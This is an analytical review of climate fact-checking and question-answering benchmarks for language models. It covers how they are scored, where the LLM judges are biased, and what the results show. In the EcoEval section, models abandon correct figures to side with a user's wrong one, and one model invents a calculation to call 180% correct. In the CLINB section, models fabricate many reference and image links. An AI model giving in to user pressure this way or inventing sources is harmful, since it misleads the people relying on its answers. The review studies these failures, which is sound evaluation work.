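Large models can judge most Climate-FEVER claims correctly without reading the Wikipedia sentences that come with them. Later climate tests use other evidence, such as research papers, IPCC reports and charts, and some supply none. A test can show whether a model follows a source only if the model receives the source and needs it to answer correctly. Several of the best-known climate tests don't meet this condition, so a model could score well on them and still be unfaithful to its sources.

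### Research papers

SciFact, from 2020, set the pattern for tests based on research papers. It contains about 1,400 biomedical claims, according to *CLIMATEVIZ* (Su, Si and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote the claims, and each is paired with abstracts from research papers. A system has to decide whether an abstract supports the claim, refutes it or contains too little information to tell.

ClimateCheck applies this idea to climate claims from social media. *The ClimateCheck Shared Task* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) describes the first edition of this competition, in which 13 research teams ran their systems on the same data. A system receives a claim, searches 394,269 abstracts on climate and environmental science for evidence, and labels each abstract it finds with one of SciFact's three labels. ClimateCheck has no overall verdict on a claim, whereas in Climate-FEVER a single piece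 of evidence can decide the verdict.

Few of the claims are posts in their original wording. The organisers took claims from existing datasets and rewrote them as tweet-style statements that each make one point, according to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025). The datasets include Reddit and Twitter posts, synthetic claims based on news reports, and Climate-FEVER itself, as Ehrhart, Burel and Troncy (2026) note in *ClimateSense at ClimateCheck 2026*.

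*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) presents the second edition, which increased the number of claims from 435 to 958, with 4,927 labelled claim-abstract pairs. The same five annotators worked on both editions, and their agreement on the training pairs was 0.73 (kappa), compared with about 0.3 (alpha) for Climate-FEVER's annotators. The two statistics aren't identical, but the difference is large, and ClimateCheck's simpler claims and stable group of annotators probably both contributed to it.

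### Relevant papers that nobody labelled

The 958 claims and 394,269 abstracts form about 378 million possible pairs. The organisers followed the practice of TREC, a long-running series of tests for search engines, in which people label only documents that search systems have already ranked highly. If those systems missed a relevant abstract, it has no label.

ClimateCheck scores the search with two measures. Recall@K is the share of a claim's labelled evidence that appears in the system's first *K* results, where evidence means abstracts that support or refute the claim. Binary Preference (Bpref) ignores unlabelled abstracts and checks whether the evidence ranks above abstracts labelled "not enough information". In its usual form,

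Bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ (1 − *n*ᵣ / min(*R*, *N*)), summed over the evidence abstracts *r* that the system found.

*R* is the number of abstracts labelled as evidence, and *N* is the number labelled "not enough information". For each *r*, *n*ᵣ is the number of "not enough information" abstracts ranked above it, capped at min(*R*, *N*).

Suppose a claim has four evidence abstracts, A to D, and two labelled "not enough information", X and Y. A system returns A, an unlabelled abstract, X, B and another unlabelled abstract, in that order. Recall@5 is 0.5 because the system found two of the four evidence abstracts. For Bpref, A scores 1 because no labelled abstract ranks above it, B scores 1 − 1/2 because X ranks above it, and C and D score 0. The total is 1.5 out of 4, or 0.375.

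The unlabelled abstracts in this example may be excellent evidence, but they add nothing to the score and take places that C and D could have filled. Bpref therefore only partly solves the problem when lists are this short. Ehrhart and colleagues improved their results by submitting ten abstracts per claim instead of the required five, and they attribute the improvement to Bpref.

The scores also can't reach 1. The test set has 1,015 evidence abstracts for 163 claims, or about six per claim, so five results can't include all the evidence for an average claim.

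### The 2026 results

The table shows the official scores, and its last column gives an automatic estimate of how good the unlabelled abstracts were. Label F1 measures how well each system labelled the abstracts. The 2025 winner ran on the same test claims.

| System | Recall@5 | Bpref | Label F1 | Unlabelled abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner (Ant Bridge) | 0.451 | 0.495 | 0.725 | – |
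| ClimateSense | 0.443 | 0.489 | 0.740 | 0.559 |
| berkbubus | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.328 | 0.554 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.403 | 0.459 | 0.679 | 0.606 |
| gardlz | 0.364 | 0.314 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| DFKI-IML | 0.352 | 0.401 | 0.620 | 0.568 |
| ytsoneva | 0.094 | 0.116 | 0.148 | 0.672 |

ClimateSense, the system by Ehrhart and colleagues, came first in 2026. It used keyword search to find 5,000 candidates per claim, five small models to rank them, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to label the top-ranked ones. It had far more training data than the 2025 winner but was slightly worse at finding evidence.

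Abu Ahmad and colleagues produced the last column by using software to match each unlabelled abstract with the most similar labelled evidence for the same claim. A small classifier then estimated the probability that the abstract and its match gave the same verdict. Each abstract's score is the average of this probability and the abstract's similarity to its match, and only the highest-scoring unlabelled abstract for each claim counts.

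The team in last place, ytsoneva, had the highest score on this measure. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ytsoneva lost points on the official measures for finding evidence that nobody had judged. But the comparison favours ytsoneva, because it returned about four unlabelled abstracts per claim and the other teams returned about two. The best of four will usually score higher than the best of two, even if their average quality is the same. The comparison between the baseline and ClimateSense is fairer, because both returned just under two unlabelled abstracts per claim. The baseline did better on unlabelled abstracts and worse on the official measures, which suggests that missing labels can affect the ranking.

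The second step, labelling the abstracts, is the same decision that a verifier makes in a faithfulness check. The most common error was to label an abstract as supporting when it contained too little information. ClimateSense did this with 27% of such abstracts, although its prompt instructed the model to rely only on what the abstract explicitly states and to choose "not enough information" when in doubt. DFKI-IML, whose best model was GPT-4o-mini, did it with 48%, and also labelled 39% of the refuting abstracts as supporting. A verifier that made these errors would make an unfaithful assistant look more faithful than it is.

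Some claims are hard to check against research papers. The systems were best at recognising refutations of claims that the effects of climate change are not bad, and worst with claims that climate policies won't work or that climate science is unreliable. Abu Ahmad and colleagues point out that the policy claims are often about values or economics, and that a scientific abstract is poorly suited to answering someone who distrusts science. No system found the labelled evidence on the claim that the US weather agency NOAA has adjusted its records to make the past look colder.

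### Expert assessments

An IPCC report has already weighed thousands of papers against each other, so a system that checks claims against it doesn't have to rely on a few abstracts. Climinator, which Leippold and colleagues presented in the journal *npj Climate Action* in 2025, takes this approach. Its developers' post *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate* describes a debate between language models:

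1. Several "advocate" models receive the same claim. Most can use only a fixed set of sources, such as the IPCC's sixth report or the reports of the World Meteorological Organization. One is a general model of the GPT-4 type without such a restriction.
2. Each advocate gives a verdict and its reasons.
3. A "mediator" model compares the verdicts. If the advocates disagree, it prompts further discussion and then writes a final verdict.

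Climinator's developers report that it had higher precision and recall than off-the-shelf models on complex climate claims, but the post gives no figures. On detailed claims about regional temperatures, GPT-4o tended to give generic statements or incomplete references, while Climinator's advocates could cite specific passages. This comparison doesn't show that the debate helps, because Climinator also had documents that GPT-4o lacked. A single model with the same documents would be a better control.

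The developers also added an advocate that imitates climate denial to see whether the system could withstand its arguments. The final verdict tests factuality because the mediator has to judge which sources deserve more trust, as well as whether each advocate represented its sources accurately.

### Charts

Much climate evidence is in charts. For ClimateViz, Su and colleagues collected 2,896 charts from six sources, including NOAA, the UK Met Office and the EU's Copernicus programme. Volunteers on the research website Zooniverse wrote true claims about the charts, and two experts kept those that a reader could verify from the chart alone. GPT-4o then produced false versions, for example by reversing a trend or swapping one measure for another. ClimateViz contains 49,862 claims, each of which its chart supports, refutes or does not settle.

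Some labels in the last group are debatable. To create claims that the chart could not settle, Su and colleagues replaced specific details with vaguer ones, such as "Florida" with "a coastal region". But a chart showing that rainfall increased in Florida also shows that it increased in a coastal region. Two experts checked these claims, but a strict reader might still call some of them supported.

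The paper's summary reports 76% to 78% accuracy for the best models and 89% for a human expert who saw the same chart and caption. The detailed results include higher scores, such as 84.6% for OpenAI's o3 when it had to list the relevant facts along with its verdict, up from 59.3% when it gave only a verdict. The human figure comes from 150 examples and has a margin of error of about five points, so the true gap between o3 and the expert may be small. When Su and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, o3 fell from 84.6% to 67.5%. These large swings suggest that the scores depend on the prompt as well as on the ability to read charts.

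In a sample of 300 ClimateViz claims, only 13% required interpreting uncertainty, such as error bars. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about whether models respect the limits of a finding.

*MMClima* (Sheikh, Abid and colleagues, 2026) adds questions about figures from IPCC reports and the website Our World in Data. Models have to produce an answer, such as the warming level at which a curve first passes 20%, while in ClimateViz they only have to judge a claim they are given. GPT-5 did best of eight models, with 73% on multiple-choice questions, 84% on yes-or-no questions and 59% on open questions. Llama 3.3 70B graded the open questions, but it can't process images, so it had to rely on text about the figure.

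Only about 4,000 of MMClima's 104,902 questions are figure questions. The rest are text questions that software generated from Wikipedia articles and YouTube transcripts. Sheikh and colleagues describe all of them as expert-validated and report that five experts spent more than 210 hours on the review. If that is their combined time, the experts averaged about seven seconds per question.

### Questions without a source

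In MMClima's text questions, the model doesn't see the article or transcript behind the question. One asks for Switzerland's average carbon footprint according to a 2022 report, so the model has to answer from memory or guess. ClimaQA, an earlier test, has the same three formats: multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank, and free-form questions. Language models generated its questions from climate science textbooks. Experts validated the 566 questions in ClimaQA-Gold, but not the 3,000 in ClimaQA-Silver.

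The best model on MMClima's text questions was a Llama 3.3 70B that Sheikh and colleagues had trained on about 80,000 other questions from the same collection. Its overall score rose from 71 to 78 after this training. It had become better at recalling facts of this kind, but the test does not measure whether it would also follow a document more closely.

Some of the scoring methods are weak even as tests of recall. MMClima scores free-form answers by their similarity to a reference answer. Mistral 7B scored 92 out of 100 on these and Llama 3.3 70B scored 88, even though Mistral got only 34% of the multiple-choice questions right, not far above chance, and Llama got 80%. In the gap-filling questions, an exact match counts for 45% of the score and similarity for the rest, so a model that answers "12 tonnes" when the correct answer is "14 tonnes" could get nearly half marks.

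In *EcoEval*, Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes tested whether models keep to a correct figure when the user believes a wrong one. They asked for a climate fact, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2024, then asked again in a prompt where the user believed the figure was half the true value, twice the true value or a value with the wrong sign. Across all models, 32% of answers moved towards the user's figure when it was half the true value, 19% when it was double and 11% when the sign was wrong.

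EcoEval also included a simulated user who objected after the model had answered. A plain objection changed 8% of the answers, and an objection with a figure twice the true value changed 23%. In one conversation, Llama 4 Scout correctly answered that the oceans had absorbed about 93% of the planet's extra heat. When the user claimed to have read that the answer was 180, the model made up a calculation and concluded that 180% seemed correct. An assistant might also give up a figure from its retrieved passages under such pressure, but EcoEval didn't test this because the models had no passages.

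Another part of EcoEval tests whether models will invent climate content when asked. Lechtenbörger and colleagues asked for tweets, newspaper articles and scientific papers with made-up data that denied climate change or exaggerated it.

| Requested content | Denial: refused | Exaggeration: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | 17% | 9% |
| Scientific paper | 19% | 10% |
| Tweet | 21% | 23% |

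Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model that refused more than half of the requests. These rates measure how often models deceive when asked, not how often they add unsupported claims to honest answers, so a model that refuses every such request may still invent a reference when a student asks for one.

### Temperatures from memory

In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recall numbers that rarely appear in ordinary text. They asked models for the average July temperature from 1991 to 2020 at each of 15,395 grid points covering the world's land. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The reference temperatures came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

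Of the models Kuznetsov and colleagues tested, GPT-5 did best, with a root-mean-square error (which gives extra weight to large misses) of 3.5°C. ClimateGPT 70B did worst, at 10.2°C, so its training on climate texts had not given it reliable figures. GPT-5's error rose from 1.9°C at elevations below 500 metres to more than 8°C above 2,000 metres. The models also relied on place names, as errors grew by 27% on average when the prompts gave only coordinates, without the country, region or city.

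The models did much worse on local warming. GPT-5 estimated that land had warmed by an average of 0.96°C between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024, close to the 1.05°C in ERA5. But its estimates for individual places had almost no correlation with the actual pattern. Someone who found the global figure accurate might then trust a local figure that was little better than a guess. An assistant that answers local questions needs to look up the data, and these results don't measure how faithfully it would report them.

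### What users ask

Most of these tests use short questions with short answers. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, March 2026) compared ClimaQA with about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked chatbots. Half came from ClimateQ&A, the assistant for IPCC and IPBES reports, and the rest from two public collections of general chatbot conversations. A language model labelled each question by topic, what the user wanted and the form of answer it called for.

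About 60% of ClimaQA's questions were fact lookups, roughly 40 percentage points more than among users' questions. ClimaQA's share of questions about atmospheric science was also higher, by about 63 points. Users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, and often wanted advice or help with a text. Their questions mostly needed answers in paragraphs or lists, while ClimaQA's questions required a single value, a brief statement or a choice between options. The differences in purpose and form remained when Liu and colleagues compared only questions about atmospheric science.

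The results apply less widely than the paper's title suggests, because the comparison used only one benchmark, ClimaQA. MMClima has a section on climate policy, and CLINB takes its questions from a chatbot's logs. The users had agreed to share their conversations, and most wrote in English.

A high score on ClimaQA's short questions is weak evidence that a model's longer answers will stay close to their sources, because long answers are more likely to contain unsupported claims.

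Liu and colleagues also found that the topics in the IPCC's sixth report closely match those users ask about, and they recommend the report as a basis for new tests and climate assistants. They compared only topics, so the report may not contain the answers to what users ask. Public awareness and communication are also much less prominent in the report than in users' questions.

The table below summarises the tests. "Faithfulness" here means only that the test depends on whether the given evidence supports a claim or an answer. None of these tests checks each claim in a model's own long answer against the passages the model received.

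| Test | Task | Evidence | Who labelled or checked it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Judge a claim against an abstract | Biomedical abstracts | Experts wrote the claims | Faithfulness |
| ClimateCheck | Find abstracts and judge a claim against them | 394,269 abstracts | Five annotators | Search quality, then faithfulness |
| Climinator | Reach a verdict on a claim | IPCC and other reports, plus one model's memory | Not given in the developers' post | Factuality |
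| ClimateViz | Judge a claim against a chart | 2,896 charts | Volunteers, GPT-4o and two experts | Faithfulness |
| MMClima, figures | Answer a question about a figure | IPCC and Our World in Data figures | Annotators and experts | Mostly faithfulness |
| MMClima, text | Answer a question | None supplied | Language models and five experts | Recall of facts |
| ClimaQA | Answer a textbook question | None supplied | Language models, with experts for the Gold set | Recall of facts |
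| EcoEval | Keep to a correct figure; refuse to invent data | None supplied | GPT-4.1-mini graded the figures | Factuality under pressure; refusal |
| July temperatures | Give a temperature for a place | None supplied | Comparison with ERA5 data | Recall of facts |

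## Open-ended climate answers judged by scientists

Grading a long answer about emission scenarios or attribution studies takes a reader who knows the subject, whereas a program can mark a multiple-choice question. Two studies, both from teams that included Google DeepMind researchers, have recruited such readers for climate questions.

The earlier study, *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023), tested seven models on 300 questions. A third of the questions were popular Google searches, a third were climate myths rephrased as questions, and GPT-4 wrote the rest from Wikipedia articles. The models answered in three or four sentences. Three raters with relevant education scored every answer on four dimensions of presentation (style, clarity, linguistic correctness and tone) and four of content (accuracy, specificity, completeness, and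 how well the answer conveys scientific uncertainty).

Most of the models wrote well, but their content scored much lower. ChatGPT had the best scores for style, clarity and correctness, all above 4.5 out of 5, and the worst for completeness (2.26) and uncertainty (2.05). Falcon 180B, an open model, led on all four content dimensions, with 3.81 for accuracy but only 2.55 for uncertainty. Raters' most common complaint about GPT-4 was missing uncertainty, which they noted in 77% of ratings.

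An answer of three or four sentences has little room for caveats, but the models also used some of that room on tangents. One model, when asked whether we are heading towards an ice age, answered no and then discussed heatwaves and sea-level rise.

### How much the raters' help mattered

To help the raters, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer for every dimension and had to support its objections about content with quotations from Wikipedia. Another group rated GPT-4's answers without seeing these critiques.

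| Dimension | GPT-4's score, raters with critiques | GPT-4's score, raters without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| Clarity | 4.34 | 4.57 |
| Correctness | 4.38 | 4.74 |
| Tone | 3.26 | 4.35 |
| Accuracy | 3.67 | 4.49 |
| Specificity | 3.13 | 4.41 |
| Completeness | 2.61 | 4.32 |
| Uncertainty | 2.21 | 3.38 |

With critiques, presentation scored an average of 1.2 points higher than content. Without them, the difference was 0.4 points, and most of it came from the low score for uncertainty.

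Bulian and colleagues argue that the critiques helped raters notice real faults. They wrote 30 examples, each with a known fault, and a majority of three raters spotted 77% of the faults with critiques and 60% without. But this test doesn't measure how often critiques lead raters to report faults that aren't there, and the researchers acknowledge this risk. The size of the gap between presentation and content is therefore uncertain. Both groups of raters found GPT-4 worst at conveying uncertainty, so that conclusion is safer.

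Telling GPT-4 about the criteria raised its completeness score from 2.72 to 2.97 and its uncertainty score from 2.73 to 2.92, but lowered its style score from 4.33 to 4.10. Retraining similarly made ClimateGPT more faithful but its writing stiffer.

Bulian and colleagues also had people check whether Wikipedia passages supported the key points of GPT-4's answers. Passages fully or partly supported 67% of the key points, but answers with better support did not get higher content scores (the correlation with accuracy was 0.03). One reason is that a support check doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Another may be that GPT-4 suggested the Wikipedia article after it had written the answer, so a correct statement could lack support because the article was a poor choice.

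### How CLINB was built

CLINB (Climate Intelligence Benchmark), from November 2025, uses questions from ChatClimate's logs. Answers can be up to 500 words long, may include images, and must list their sources with web addresses.

Huebscher and colleagues worked with three groups of people. The "Scientists" were six senior academics from their own team, five of them climate scientists with leading roles in IPCC or US national assessments. The "Experts" were 40 active academics, mostly PhD students and postdocs. The "Advocates" were 17 people who run public workshops about IPCC reports. The work had three phases:

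1. *Drafting.* Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, proposed an outline and then a full answer, and a person corrected both. Each question received at least three of these "hybrid" answers, 92% of them from Experts. The model also wrote one answer alone, with web search, and merged the existing answers into another. This produced 1,330 answers.
2. *Comparing.* Experts and Advocates read the answers in pairs, chose the better one and ticked the reasons. They recorded 8,654 preferences, about two per pair.
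3. *Writing grading guides.* Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, turned the answers and preferences into a draft guide for each question. A guide lists the essential concepts and common mistakes, and describes what an answer needs for each band of marks. The Scientists then revised it.

One question was about the CESM1 Large Ensemble, a large set of simulations with a single climate model. According to Gemini's account of how it wrote the guide, the answer with the most votes named the wrong atmospheric component, CAM4 instead of CAM5. The preferences were also circular, as when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because some raters cared more about clarity and others about accuracy. The guide therefore grades clarity and accuracy separately, so a clear answer that names the wrong component still loses marks.

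The scientists found the drafts impressive but sometimes shallow. For a question about limiting warming to a target, the draft guide ignored scenarios in which the temperature overshoots the target. Some drafts were also overconfident. Huebscher and colleagues attribute this to the published literature, which over-represents positive findings.

### How a judge model compares two answers

Six models answered the questions: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and the two Gemini models. The seventh answer in the comparison was the hybrid that people had ranked highest for each question.

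The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the question, two anonymized answers, the grading guide, some general criteria, and a list of which links worked. It graded both answers on each criterion and then named a winner. Because LLM judges can favour whichever answer comes first, it compared each pair of answers six times, three times in each order. An answer won the "battle" if it received a majority of the verdicts; otherwise, the battle was a tie. There were 4,147 battles, about 197 for each pair of competitors.

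Battles of this kind are familiar from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, and CLINB does the same with its battles. This model gives every competitor a score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, competitor A with score *a* beats competitor B with score *b* with probability

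P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Software searches for the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Two sides with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A 200-point lead gives the stronger side about a 76% chance, according to a University at Buffalo page on chess ratings. A competitor that wins three out of four battles against another should be about 191 points ahead (400 × log₁₀(3)).

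The scale of the scores is arbitrary. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000 as a purely cosmetic step that puts the scores in the same range as chess ratings. CLINB's overall scores average 1,000 within each comparison, so scores from a comparison of seven competitors can't be compared directly with scores from a comparison of five. A single set of scores also can't represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The percentages below are the win rates the formula predicts from the scores, so the actual share of wins between two competitors may differ.

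### Knowledge at the level of a PhD

The table gives the judge's scores and, for the five competitors that the Experts compared as well, the Experts' scores for knowledge.

| Competitor | Overall (judge) | Knowledge (judge) | Citations (judge) | Knowledge (Experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 1167 | 1104 | 975 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1153 | 1219 | 1067 |
| o3 | 1018 | 1066 | 846 | 1078 |
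| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 954 | 949 | 970 |
| Hybrid | 945 | 868 | 913 | 831 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 915 | 885 | 981 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 868 | 813 | 875 | – |

All four models that the Experts rated beat the hybrid answers on knowledge. The Experts' scores imply that the models would win 69% to 81% of knowledge comparisons. Huebscher and colleagues conclude that these models match or exceed PhD-level people in knowledge and presentation.

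The result for knowledge is well supported, but the people in the comparison were editing a weaker model's draft. The software set a target of about 300 words for drafts, while the competing models could use up to 500. The study does not include answers that specialists wrote unaided and without a time limit.

It is unclear whether the editing improved the drafts much. A hybrid ranked first for 70% of questions, but roughly 70% of the candidates were hybrids, so this is about the rate expected by chance. Across all raters, the Experts' hybrids had an Elo score of 1007, below the 1033 for answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote alone with web search. The hybrids beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main contest, but there the model had no search, and each hybrid was the best of several.

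Hybrids by the Advocates scored higher, at 1044. The Advocates searched more, annotated more and added more evidence by hand, so effort may have mattered more than specialist knowledge. But they weren't typical members of the public, since nine of the 17 had a PhD and 14 had contributed to research.

A knowledgeable model could still misread a question. One user asked about impact attribution, which estimates how far climate change worsened the consequences of an extreme event. Claude Opus 4.1 instead gave a comprehensive answer about event attribution, which estimates how much more likely climate change made the event itself.

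### Links written from memory

The six models had no web search, but the prompt included instructions to "carry out the necessary research" and give a valid web address for every source, so they wrote all the addresses from memory. The models invented between 10% and 25% of their reference links, and o3 had the highest share, at about 25%. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the most references and had the largest share of valid links.

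The models did much worse with images. When images were optional, most models usually left them out, and GPT-5 linked to none. When the prompt required an image, the models invented 50% to 80% of the image links. An image link usually has to match the address of one particular file, which a model has probably seen far less often in training than the address of a well-known report.

These figures come from checking whether each web address leads to a page, so a failed link doesn't prove that the document is invented. In one of CLINB's published examples, a user asked which data and tools are best for modelling and disclosing climate risk. Two of a model's seven references failed the check: IFRS S2, a standard for company reports on climate risk, and a set of climate scenarios from a network of central banks. Both documents exist, so only the addresses were wrong or out of date.

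The hybrid answer to the same question also had seven references, and the check rejected one. Two more pointed to files an editor had uploaded to the project's own software. The check did not count these as invalid, although no outside reader could open them. In this case, a reader would have had more trouble with the human-edited references than with the model's, even though Huebscher and colleagues describe people as immune to inventing web addresses.

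CLINB's check also doesn't test whether a working page supports the claim, and up to half of the sources were inaccessible to the software, for example because of a paywall. The rate of unsupported claims could therefore be higher or lower than the rate of invented links.

Search reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that models and agents with web access invented 3% to 13% of the links they gave. They used a web archive to distinguish invented pages from dead ones.

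### The same answers without the link check

The judge had to treat facts that depended on an invalid reference as missing from the answer, and to reward the answer with more valid references. To measure how much each part of the method mattered, Huebscher and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time and reran the contest with the same answers. The scores in the first column differ slightly from the main results because they were calculated separately.

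| Competitor | Full method | No link penalty | Simple prompt | No question-specific guides | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1157 | 1230 | 1314 | 1185 | 1096 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1144 | 1087 | 1094 | 1165 | 1139 |
| o3 | 1019 | 1321 | 1504 | 1016 | 1011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 968 | 1055 | 1037 | 955 | 962 |
| Hybrid | 945 | 749 | 567 | 869 | 1010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 908 | 777 | 740 | 936 | 917 |
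| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 860 | 781 | 744 | 873 | 866 |

Removing the link penalty had a dramatic effect on o3. With the penalty, o3 is 125 points behind Claude Opus 4.1, and its chance of beating it is

1 / (1 + 10^((1144 − 1019)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 2.05) ≈ 33%.

Without the penalty, o3 is 234 points ahead:

1 / (1 + 10^((1087 − 1321)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.26) ≈ 79%.

o3's answers were detailed, well organised and full of figures, which makes them look convincing. About a quarter of its links were invented, but a judge that doesn't know which links work can't tell these from the others. The hybrid answers moved the other way, from 945 to 749, because they contained less detail but more reliable links.

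The ranking with the penalty is better for readers who have to trace each claim to a source. For readers who only want correct information, the penalty is too harsh, because it gives no credit for a true statement if the model got one character of the address wrong.

With the simple prompt, which only asked the judge to choose the better answer, o3 reached 1504 and the hybrids fell to 567, so a hybrid would beat o3 about once in 220 battles. Huebscher and colleagues attribute this to known biases of LLM judges, which tend to favour style over substance and text by other models over text by people. The lack of a link check probably contributed too, since the scores without the penalty moved in the same direction.

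With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the hybrids rose to 1010, level with o3. Huebscher and colleagues attribute this to the weaker judge often failing to discount facts with invalid references. But that should have helped o3 and hurt the hybrids, as removing the penalty did. A better explanation may be that the judge favored the hybrids' style, since they began as drafts from the same model.

In another variation, the judge used Gemini's draft guides without the scientists' revisions, and no score changed by more than the margin of error. The revisions may have mattered for individual answers, but the ranking didn't depend on them.

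### Why the guides rewarded unsourced statements

A grading guide lists the facts a good answer should contain, so the judge can recognise these facts as correct without a source. The prompt also tells the judge to focus most on the question-specific guide. Huebscher and colleagues noticed in the judge's written reasons that it often gave high marks to statements that matched the guide but had no valid reference. Without the guide, it was stricter in applying the rule that unsupported claims don't count.

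Suppose the guide for the question about CESM1 lists CAM5 as the correct atmospheric component, and an answer names CAM5 but cites an invented paper. A judge with the guide knows that CAM5 is right and is tempted to give credit, whereas a judge without it has only the invalid link to go by. Judges who have the guide therefore shift from testing source-grounding towards testing factuality.

This pattern comes from reading the judge's explanations, and the paper doesn't quantify it. Its effect on the ranking seems small. If the guides had done much to protect answers with invented links, o3 should have lost ground without them, but its score only fell from 1019 to 1016. The main change was at the bottom, where the hybrids fell behind Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guides were built from answers by the hybrids and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they capture the strengths and weaknesses of those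 answers best. A guide built this way may not cover mistakes that only newer models make.

### Experts, Scientists and the judge

Three Experts compared the answers in each of 1,976 battles between the top five competitors. Their verdicts differed systematically from the judge's, so the Scientists reassessed 72 of the battles on which the Experts and the judge had disagreed. The table shows the three sets of Elo scores as chances of winning.

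| Battle | Judge | Experts | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 beats the hybrid | 76% | 35% | 68% |
| GPT-5 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 35% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 beats the hybrid | 75% | 64% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 beats GPT-5 | 48% | 77% | 65% |

The judge and the Experts disagreed most about GPT-5, which the judge ranked first and the Experts ranked last. Huebscher and colleagues suspect familiarity bias, since the Experts had spent the first two phases reading Gemini's drafts and hybrid answers and may have grown used to their style. GPT-5's answers are terser and use more mathematical notation.

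This explanation is plausible but untested. A second group of Experts who had never worked with Gemini could have tested it. It also doesn't explain why the Experts liked Claude Opus 4.1 best, since its answers were not used in the first two phases.

Images appear to be another cause, based on the scores for separate dimensions. The Experts gave GPT-5 only 633 for images, compared with 1486 for the hybrids, but rated its knowledge higher than the hybrids' and about equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A reader who wants a good chart can reasonably prefer a hybrid, although the Scientists treated images as secondary. The judge gave GPT-5 a score of 905 for images, higher than o3's, although GPT-5 had provided none. Huebscher and colleagues suggest that the judge has difficulty giving a low score to one aspect of an answer that is strong overall.

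The Experts may also have missed differences in content. Their knowledge scores were closer together than the judge's, which Huebscher and colleagues attribute to the time it takes to check every technical detail. Images and references are easier to check, at least superficially. Bulian and colleagues' raters similarly overlooked many faults in content until they read a critique that identified them.

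The Scientists largely agreed with the judge on GPT-5, but their scores are too imprecise to support the judge strongly. They judged 72 battles, only about seven per pair of competitors, and the margins of error on their scores range from 111 to 144 points. GPT-5 scored 1040 ± 115 and the hybrid 910 ± 115. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5's chance of beating the hybrid could be anywhere from about 45% to 84%. The only two competitors whose ranges don't overlap are Claude Opus 4.1, at the top, and the hybrid, at the bottom.

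The judge and the Experts disagreed in all 72 battles, so the battles also can't be used to estimate how often the Scientists would agree with the judge in general. Some agreement was to be expected, because the Scientists had revised the guides that the judge used. But they did not always side with the judge. On the question about climate-risk data, they preferred the model's answer for its style and clarity, while the judge preferred the hybrid because it discussed uncertainty at length and had fewer invalid references.

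### Newer models and search

The models tested in CLINB date from 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the knowledge scores may understate what current models can do. The rates of invented links apply to older models without search, so newer models need testing both with and without it. Huebscher and colleagues plan to test systems with search and to update the guides as models improve.

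In a later study by much of the same team, *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists and a Gemini assistant with search wrote a report on the stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards. People had to add a document to a shared evidence panel before the report could cite it, which makes invented references much less likely. The group produced the report in about 46 person-hours, and the scientists contributed 58% of the final content. The assistant still made occasional mistakes with sources, for example when reconciling the numbering of references from different sections.

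## Invented references and references that do not support the claim

To check a reference, a reader must confirm that the cited work exists with the stated details, and then that it supports the sentence. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that a list of sources often shows only that the works exist, and sometimes does not show even that reliably.

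*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct reference to a real paper that does not support the claim. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". But according to the paper it cited, the answers to SimpleQA's questions should not change over time.

### How often models invent references

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. The models came from 13 companies and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt named a well-known paper and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. A program then looked for each title:

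1. It searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and Google Scholar.
2. If it found no match, it searched the wider web.
3. If that failed too, a language model reread the reference, in case the program had misread the title, and the search started again.

The program counted a reference as valid if its title was at least about 90% similar to a real work's title, which allows a long title to differ by one or two words. It ignored authors, venue and year, so a real title with the wrong authors would pass.

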